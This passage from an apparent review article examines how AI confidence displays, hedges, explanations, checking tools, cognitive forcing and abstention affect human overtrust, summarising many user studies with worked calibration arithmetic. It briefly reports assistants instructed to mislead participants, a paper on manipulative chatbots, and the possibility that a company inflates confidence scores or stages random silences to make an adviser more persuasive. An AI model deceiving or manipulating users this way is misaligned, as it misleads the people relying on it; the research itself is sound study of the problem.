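The expected calibration error is 0.10. Suppose a user would get 80% of either set of questions right without help. When the agent states 90% confidence, it is right only 70% of the time, so the user should keep their own answer. But the displayed 90% makes switching look better, and a user who always switches gets 35 of those 50 questions right instead of 40.

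The loss comes entirely from questions on which the two disagree. If each question has two possible answers, and the user and the agent make mistakes independently, they disagree on 19 of the 50. The user is right on 12 of these and the agent on seven. An agent that was really right 90% of the time would be right in about 69% of its disagreements with this user, but this one is right in 37%. In the quiz tournaments, too, Gor and colleagues found that when players and AI agents disagreed, the agents' confidence predicted who was right little better than chance.

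The same calibration error can be harmless to another user. Someone who is right only 65% of the time should switch to the agent's answer when it states 90% confidence and keep their own when it states 60%, and they would do both by following the uncorrected display. Miscalibration leads to a wrong choice only when the agent's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of the user's own accuracy.

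A low calibration error also doesn't make a display useful. This agent is right on 65 of its 100 answers, so if it stated 65% every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the display wouldn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. If ties count as half, the agent's actual stated confidence gives an AUC of only 0.55.

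Changing the agent's 90% to 70% would fix the calibration but leave the AUC at 0.55, because the answers would stay in the same order of confidence. The more accurate user would avoid five mistakes, but only because they would see that they should never switch to the agent's answer. The 70% figure is also somewhat uncertain, since 35 right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

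### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model may have a fairly good internal estimate of whether its answer is right but not convey it to the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach users. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. They measured confidence on the multiple-choice questions as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

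The experiments involved 301 people in the United States, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. They estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence. In the first set of experiments, 122 of them read the models' default explanations.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
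|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, while people did only slightly better than guessing. People's estimates were also much less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. Expertise didn't seem to help. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's expected calibration error was about 0.29 whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

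The size of the overestimate may not be typical. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so they probably included more hard questions than a user would normally ask, and participants could not have known this. The difference in how well people and models told correct answers from incorrect ones is more informative, because both were measured on the same answers.

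Steyvers and colleagues then gave another 179 people explanations that varied in certainty and length. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons.

People trusted an answer more when it was worded more confidently, which suggests that they understood the hedges. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement of certainty). Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, so much of the hedging was misleading.

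To estimate the effect of hedging that reflects the model's confidence, the researchers reanalysed these results using only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In these cases, people's calibration and discrimination were both better than with the default explanations, for all three models. But nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who did might pay more attention to its hedges. The researchers also tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, which could exaggerate the improvement, but they report that other settings made little difference.

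Knowing better when the model was right didn't make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues explain that most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts the model's answer could look for a better one or ask an expert, so a display may be more useful in practice than these results suggest.

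### Learning to correct a misleading display

Miscalibration would matter less if users could learn that an agent's 90% means 70%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, people watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

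The AI was "right" in half of the rounds for everyone, but its pattern of confidence varied between groups. In the reversed condition, the AI showed more confidence when it was wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

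People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the displayed confidence, c, into the user's belief that the AI is right, v:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the user's baseline trust, and w is how strongly the user responds to differences in displayed confidence. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the displayed confidence as shown. After each result, both numbers change in proportion to how wrong the user's belief was, much as in the delta rule.

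At the start, a typical participant treated a displayed 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 rounds, while w rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. At those averages, a participant would treat a displayed 50% as about a 13% chance that the AI was right, and a displayed 90% as more than 98%. People had learned to distrust the AI when it showed middling confidence, but not in general.

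The reversed display was much harder to use, and 44% of people in that group never learned how, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. The average of 69% therefore combines people who learned to read the display backwards with people who mostly gave up on it. A real robot's confidence could plausibly be partly reversed, though a complete reversal would be strange. In fog, for example, a robot's camera might produce high-confidence readings because it misses the obstacles that would have lowered the confidence.

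Learning was probably easier in this experiment than it would be with a real agent. The AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of them correctly, whereas the models tested by Steyvers and colleagues gave a much weaker signal. With a weak signal, people would need to see many more results to tell whether a confident mistake was bad luck or a sign of overconfidence.

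People also learned the outcome after every round, so the experiment can't show whether they could correct the display without feedback. The learning rule suggests they couldn't, because it depends on the user seeing results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. After choosing one of three options, people saw an AI's suggestion and confidence score and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between groups.

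| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was only ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. They had practised with it before the main task, but without feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident.

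In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but they overcorrected. Among people with the overconfident AI, average trust in its predictions fell to 4.4, compared with 5.0 among those given the same help with a well-calibrated AI, although both AIs were equally accurate. They adopted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice, and their results did not improve significantly overall.

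This suggests that warning people about a bad display is a poor substitute for fixing it. If a developer knows that an AI's confidence scores are ten points too high on average, a corrected score is easier for users than an instruction to discount the score by some unspecified amount.

Experiments also suggest that people need feedback to judge an agent's track record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with an assistant instructed to argue for particular answers. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they accepted the position of a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The assistants displayed no confidence scores, but people who can't tell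 that an adviser is always wrong are unlikely to notice when one reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time.

Feedback has limits too. People in the first of these experiments received feedback, but 61% still accepted the assistant's answer to a fifth question after it got the previous four wrong. The researchers had chosen a fifth question that left people very unsure of their own answer, and this doubt probably made them easier to sway, as it seemed to in the drone simulation.

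### Numbers, hedges and "I'm not sure"

Designers can express an agent's confidence as a number or in words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that people find words more natural, while numbers are more precise. In its tests, models trained to give numbers conveyed their confidence only slightly more faithfully than models trained to hedge in words, so the choice depends mainly on how people interpret each format.

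People interpret both verbal confidence labels and percentages in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, note that individuals differ a lot in what they take "very confident" to mean. Most of the eight AI users they interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but percentages were ambiguous too. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

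In one of eight interviews, the participant thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". But a model may give a score of 85% without having checked anything, so a confidence display would cause over-reliance in people who hold this belief. Eight interviews are too few to show how common the belief is.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

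The disappearance is only partly reasonable. Once someone knows an answer is wrong, the chatbot's confidence no longer matters for that answer, but it still matters for judging the next one. A wrong answer given with 30% confidence came with fair warning, unlike one given with 85%. The people interviewed said that a confident mistake would damage their trust far more. The experiment collected only ratings of a single example, so it can't show whether people would learn to use the indicators over time or follow the advice.

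The wording of a hedge seems to matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. According to the paper's summary, people relied less on wrong answers and answered more accurately when the language model expressed uncertainty, particularly in the first person. Villavicencio and colleagues add that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

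A likely reason is that the impersonal phrase can sound like a stock disclaimer or a statement that doctors disagree. "I'm not sure" is more clearly about the answer that follows. It may also make the model seem more like a person who has reflected on what they know, which would mislead users if a designer had just attached the phrase to every reply.

A hedge is useful only if it appears where the agent is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from a "Worker" asked to place a puzzle piece, and rated out of 100 how confident the Worker seemed and how likely it was to be correct. The last column gives the difference between their average correctness ratings when the Worker was right and when it was wrong.

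| Type of message | Apparent confidence | Perceived correctness | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Described | 85.7 | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |

When the messages were generic, people couldn't tell at all whether the Worker was right. More detailed descriptions helped considerably even though the Worker sounded just as sure, presumably because people could compare the details with the instruction. Hedging helped further. Self-hedged messages, an exploratory condition, sounded as doubtful as the hedged ones but helped much less. Each condition had only about 42 people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they suggest a doubtful tone is not enough by itself.

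### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

One score for a long answer doesn't show which part of it to check. A chatbot may be right about what a drug treats and wrong about the dose. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score, a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

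None of the displays made people more accurate. People answered 66% of questions correctly without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. The red shading raised how often people agreed with the AI from 67% without a display to 73%. One explanation is that even in a wrong answer, the model generates most words with high confidence. A reader who sees one shaded word in a sentence may conclude that the rest is correct.

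The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking but didn't increase agreement. People searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% without a display, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, it didn't help them judge it better. Someone who relies on uncertainty scores instead of checking is still trusting the model, because the scores came from the same model as the answer.

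The experiment can't separate the effect of a display's detail from the effect of the estimate behind it, because the shading used the probabilities of individual words and the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The estimates may also have been too poor to help, since the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the estimates were accurate. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

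Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of a model's answers reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. The highlighting seems to have made people less willing to accept advice, rather than better at recognising good advice.

### Robots that hesitate and ask for help

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, mention earlier research in which robots communicated uncertainty through speech, graphics, movement speed and hesitation gestures. To show doubt through movement, a robot arm might start to reach for a box and stop, or a guide robot might slow down at a junction and turn its head from one corridor to the other.

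These cues can reach people who aren't reading a screen, and they come before the robot commits to an action, so there may still be time to step in. But they are imprecise. Nobody can tell from a pause whether the robot is 60% or 80% sure, and a robot may also slow down because its battery is low or someone is in the way. Similarly, a robot that looks at two exits in turn might be unsure which to take, or it might be comparing them carefully before making a well-founded choice.

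Hesitation also doesn't tell people what the robot is unsure about. Yu and colleagues describe a delivery robot that reached a crime scene in September 2022, hesitated briefly and then drove past the police tape. Onlookers were surprised and confused. The hesitation gave them no reason to think the robot had failed to understand the tape or needed help.

Yu and colleagues designed a robot to show passers-by what it was uncertain about. It looked like a small delivery robot with binocular-like lenses, which flipped open when it was supposed to be uncertain. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the scene from the robot's point of view, with the confusing object highlighted in colour and a written request for help. They could reply by speaking. The researchers wanted people to help out of curiosity, because earlier research had found that passers-by considered spoken requests from robots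 impolite.

The researchers tested it in three public places over nine days. A hidden operator controlled the robot and made it get stuck at ambiguous obstacles. At first, most people walked past without paying it much attention, which suggests that a subtle display of uncertainty is easy to miss on a busy street. The researchers then added a flagpole that waved and pointed at people, and later a two-note beep.

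Yu and colleagues conclude that involving bystanders could help robots deal with their imperfections and make the public more willing to accept them. Whether that acceptance is deserved depends on how reliably the robot detects when it is uncertain. A robot that usually stops when it can't interpret an obstacle deserves more trust than one that drives on, so it would be reasonable to trust a robot more after seeing it ask for help. But someone who has seen it stop once doesn't know how often it failed to stop when it should have. The street study couldn't test how reliably the robot detects uncertainty, because the researchers staged it.

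A fairer test would use a guide robot that is sometimes wrong. It would hesitate before wrong turns in some trials, before randomly chosen turns in others, and not at all in the rest. If people followed the robot less after any hesitation, whether or not the turn was wrong, the hesitation would only be making them more cautious. If it helped them judge when to follow the robot, they would take fewer wrong turns and about as many right ones.

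The same test would suit virtual characters. Steyvers, Warren, Villavicencio and their colleagues studied percentages and written hedges using on-screen text without a face or body, so their results may not carry over to an animated guide. A character can express doubt in its words, voice and face at once, which might make the doubt harder to miss. But these signals can also conflict. If an animated doctor smiles and holds the patient's gaze while a small label reads "60% confident", the patient may well respond to the face rather than the label.

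### Showing the agent's measured record

An alternative to displaying how sure an agent is would be to display how often it has been right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures of reliability for AI agents that carry out tasks such as changing code or managing databases. They cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with disruption, can predict its own failures and avoids severe harm. The measures of prediction include calibration and discrimination, as well as the Brier score, which combines the two:

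Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better.) The agent from the earlier example, which was right on 35 of 50 answers at 90% and 30 of 50 at 60%, has a Brier score of 0.245. It would score better, at 0.228, if it stated its overall accuracy of 65% for every answer. If it said 70% whenever it now says 90%, it would score 0.225. Its confidence therefore contains a little useful information about individual answers, but its overconfidence worsens the score by more than that information improves it.

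Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of new releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. They say consistency and the ability to predict failure most need research. A more capable agent is therefore not necessarily better at predicting when it will fail.

Developers could show users such measurements. Instead of "90% confident", a display might read "right on 35 of 50 similar questions when it was this sure". This wording would avoid the ambiguity that Warren and colleagues found in percentages, correct the stated confidence for the user, and show how much evidence there is. Users seem to want something like this. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one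 of the least common ways of checking an answer.

Developers would find it difficult to decide which past questions count as similar to the user's. An agent's record on all medical questions is a poor guide to how it will do on a rare drug interaction, but there may be only three past questions about that interaction. Narrowing the category makes the figure more relevant to the user's question but can greatly increase its margin of error.

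Users would also need to trust whoever measured the agent's record. People are poor at telling an honest mistake from an attempt to mislead them. When Jones and colleagues asked participants why an assistant had been consistently wrong, participants rated error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 on average), although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. A company that wanted people to follow its agent could inflate a confidence score or choose easy questions for the record. Results would be much harder to manipulate if an independent tester picked the questions without telling the company.

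## Other ways to reduce overtrust

A confidence display helps only if the agent can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Designers can also prepare people before they use an agent, make them think before they accept its advice, give them a way to check that advice, or change how the agent looks and behaves. Some of these remedies only make people less willing to accept advice, whether it is good or bad, so a fair test also has to count the good advice people reject.

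### Telling people where an agent fails

The easiest remedy is to warn people about an agent's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this by giving five groups different introductions to their skin-lesion AI. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also read a warning that altering a photograph could change the AI's prediction.

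In about half of the analyses, the calibration of case ratings differed significantly between the group that received the warning and the group that saw no examples. But the warned group did not differ reliably from the group that saw the same two examples without the warning, so the warning may have added little. Because participants only rated the predictions and never had to decide whether to act on one, the experiment also can't show whether a warning reduces over-reliance.

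The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in how well calibrated people's case ratings were, while which cases they happened to see explained more than 30%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with an AI matters more than advance information. But some of that 30% probably comes from how calibration is calculated rather than from what people learned. Ratings averaged about 70 out of 100, and someone who always answers 70% will look well calibrated if the AI was right on 70% of their cases and badly calibrated if it was right on 40%.

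A warning takes users little time, but it can lead them to reject good advice. When Li, Yang and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, those people rejected more of its suggestions, both wrong and correct.

One experiment suggests that broader training might do better. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web or use other sources before choosing one of four options. People who said they were more familiar with AI and chatbot terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right.

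A good training course should produce this pattern, but nobody in the experiment took one. People who know more about chatbots may also be better at research. Participants who knew more didn't agree with the chatbot's wrong answers significantly less often, so they may have done better partly by choosing well among the other options after rejecting its answer.

Practice with feedback is another form of training. In the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, the share of wrong answers on collaborative questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Teams could see which agents had done well and choose different ones for the next round, so they may have got better at picking agents as well as at judging the agents' answers. The rounds also had different themes, which could explain some of the improvement.

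### Making people think before they accept

Staff in medicine and aviation use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call similar steps in AI systems cognitive forcing. Most later work on the idea starts from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), which showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

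In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One version also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove, and how complex they rated the system on a scale from 1 to 5.

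| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Perceived complexity | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Being correct on those questions meant choosing the same ingredient as the AI, so people followed good advice about 5 points less often and bad advice 16 points less often. This suggests that they became somewhat better at telling the two apart. But good advice was three times as common, so following it less often nearly cancelled the accuracy gained by rejecting bad advice.

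Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it is unclear whether answering first works better than a pause. Both take time, and a 30-second wait on each question would add ten minutes a day for someone who asks an agent 20 questions. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

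The benefit seemed to depend partly on how much people enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57% among people high in this trait and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The drops are similar enough that forcing may have helped both groups. However, when the AI was wrong, only people with a high need for cognition made significantly better full decisions, including the choice of substitute.

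*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, describes a later experiment with less encouraging results, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They asked 214 people to review five pieces of AI writing, each with a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or illogical step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to choose its most important step and consider what would happen if that step changed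 or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered what might change accepted it most often. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Their results are weak support for using this exercise, especially since their analyses conflict. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who did no exercise.

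The exercises did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. People rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either one alone, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate. How much people like a remedy is therefore a poor guide to whether it works, but designers still have to consider it because people can stop using a system that annoys them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Riva, who expects consumers to abandon demanding systems but thinks doctors and lawyers may accept more friction when the stakes are high.

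Employers can also give people a reason to think without adding any steps. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer commission errors (following wrong automated advice) when they were accountable for their accuracy. Paying people for correct answers had a similar effect in Marcoccia's own experiments, but nearly all the advice was wrong, so the experiments don't show whether accountable people also reject more good advice. A doctor who fears blame for following a computer might well reject good advice.

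### Why explanations can help or harm

An explanation can make advice easier to check, but it can also make the advice seem so convincing that people don't bother. If checking always reveals an error, it is worth doing when:

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a user thinks the agent is right 80% of the time, a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, and checking takes three minutes. The expected loss from accepting the advice without checking is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. An explanation that cuts the checking time to one minute makes it worthwhile. But if the same explanation also raises the user's estimate of the agent's accuracy to 95%, the expected loss falls to half a minute and the user again has no reason to check.

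This calculation fits much of the evidence, though people don't usually make it. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that an explanation can help by making checking the advice more worthwhile than trusting it.

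*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) reports two experiments on tasks where people could check the AI's suggestions. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI explained its suggested solution fully, partially or not at all. The researchers used partial explanations so that people would work out the rest for themselves. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

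This makes sense if the full explanation saved people work. Someone who sees the length of every link in a suggested path can add up the lengths and compare the total with that of another route. It is much harder to check an AI's reasons for labeling a hotel review fake. Highlighted words may show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to guess whether a real guest would have written them. In Schemmer's experiment on such reviews, highlighting led people to accept more of the right advice and slightly more of the wrong advice.

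*Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites research in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, but did not improve how well people and AI performed together. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it critically. Explanations also take time to read. *Is That Clear?* mentions that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions that might expose a mistake.

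### Checking tools

People can also check an answer after they receive it, if they have a way to do so and choose to use it. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a checking tool could counter the influence of a conversational chatbot. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. They then rated how credible the assistant and its answer were.

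The conversational style made false claims more believable. Some of the claims were blatantly wrong, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational chatbot makes people less inclined to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. In an earlier conference abstract, they instead attributed the higher trust to social presence, the feeling that another person is there. The reason for the effect is therefore less well established than the effect itself.

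The researchers also randomly varied what people could do about the answer:

| Version | What the user saw |
|---|---|
| No verification | Only the answer |
| Cue | A small icon warning that the information might be incorrect |
| Required check | A button the user had to click before continuing |
| Optional check | The same kind of button, which the user could ignore |

The buttons let people see whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Credibility fell only among people who clicked, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. When the check was optional, nearly half used it, which would be slightly fewer than 60 of about 120 people if the eight combinations of style and tool had equal numbers.

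People who choose to check may already be more suspicious than those who don't, so comparing the two groups can exaggerate the tool's effect. The required check avoids this problem because everyone had to click. But it takes up every user's time, including those with correct answers, and people who must click a button repeatedly may stop reading what it shows.

Because the assistant gave everyone false information, lower credibility was always an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the tool helped people tell true answers from false ones, since it might also have made them doubt a true answer. Giving half of the participants correct information could test this. If the tool helped them tell the difference, it would lower the credibility of false answers much more than that of true ones. Liao and Sundar also measured only beliefs, so it is unclear how many participants would have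 acted on what the assistant told them.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people both true and false answers, which they could check with any source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person rather than the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to use outside sources, so an optional check may miss the people who need it most.

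Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. This was a hard test of web search, because the researchers wrote questions on which sources conflicted and took the chatbot's false answers from common misleading search results. Consulting another AI predicted accuracy overall, but when the researchers analyzed the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately, the link was significant only for the right ones. Consulting a second AI may therefore have reassured people about right answers without helping them much to catch wrong ones.

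### Making agents less human-like

According to UC Merced's profile of Holbrook's laboratory, designers should avoid making robots too human-like in some contexts, because faces, voices and gestures may increase the risk of overtrust. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar suggestion from Wagner and colleagues to avoid features that encourage people to think of robots as human.

The UC Merced evacuation experiment gives this advice some support, but about half of the participants still followed the non-humanoid robot towards danger, so making robots less human-like would at best only partly reduce overtrust. It could also make them harder to understand. Arms made the Georgia Tech robots' directions easier to follow, so a designer who wants a less human-like robot might do better to remove its face but keep its arms.

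An agent's manner is easier to change than its body. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional language. The warm manner roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with wrong answers (p = 0.03), but it also nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with right ones (p = 0.057).

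The second result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the effects are about the same size. A neutral manner therefore probably makes people less inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, without helping them judge its answers. That would still be useful where people follow a chatbot too readily, but it could do harm where they already reject good advice. Designers may also be limited in how cold they can make a chatbot seem, because participants rated even the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth on average.

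### Malfunction signals, silence and handover

A robot that has lost its way could warn people as they decide whether to follow it. An earlier warning may not be enough, since most people in the Georgia Tech experiment followed a robot that the experimenter had told them was broken. The robot could give a clearer signal by lowering its arms, turning off its guidance lights and announcing, "I can't find a safe route. Follow the exit signs."

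The experiments described here didn't test such a signal. Everyone protected themselves when the UC Merced robot switched itself off. But it switched off before giving any directions, so this doesn't show whether people would leave a robot they had already started to follow.

A malfunction signal is also useful only if the robot detects its own failures. Suppose a guide robot fails on 20 of 1,000 trips. Its detector catches 18 of these failures but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 trips, or 49 times. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, would be real. People might learn to ignore the alarms, or stop using a robot that gets 98% of trips right. If the detector misses a failure, they may also take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the robot is working.

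A chatbot can withhold an answer when it has nothing reliable to offer. This removes some bad advice, but users also lose any correct answers the chatbot withholds, as happened when researchers made GPT-5 decline to answer after it gave inconsistent replies. Withholding answers can also change how people respond to the advice the chatbot does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement.

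For each decision, people chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group always received advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and on two of the eight decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers had actually chosen those two decisions at random. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

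| Users | Always advised | Sometimes no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Occasional silence made self-rated experts more receptive. The others became slightly less receptive, but this drop was not statistically significant. The experts also reported that dealing with the advice took less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' greater receptiveness to this reduced effort, but in their own analysis it accounts for only about two percentage points of the 15-point increase.

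The AI's recommendations were always good, so accepting more of them could only help. With a less reliable AI, the same policy might increase over-reliance. Users could not infer from the silences when the AI was likely to be wrong, yet the silences made self-rated experts more willing to accept its advice. A company could make a poor AI adviser more persuasive by describing it as selective and having it stay silent at random.

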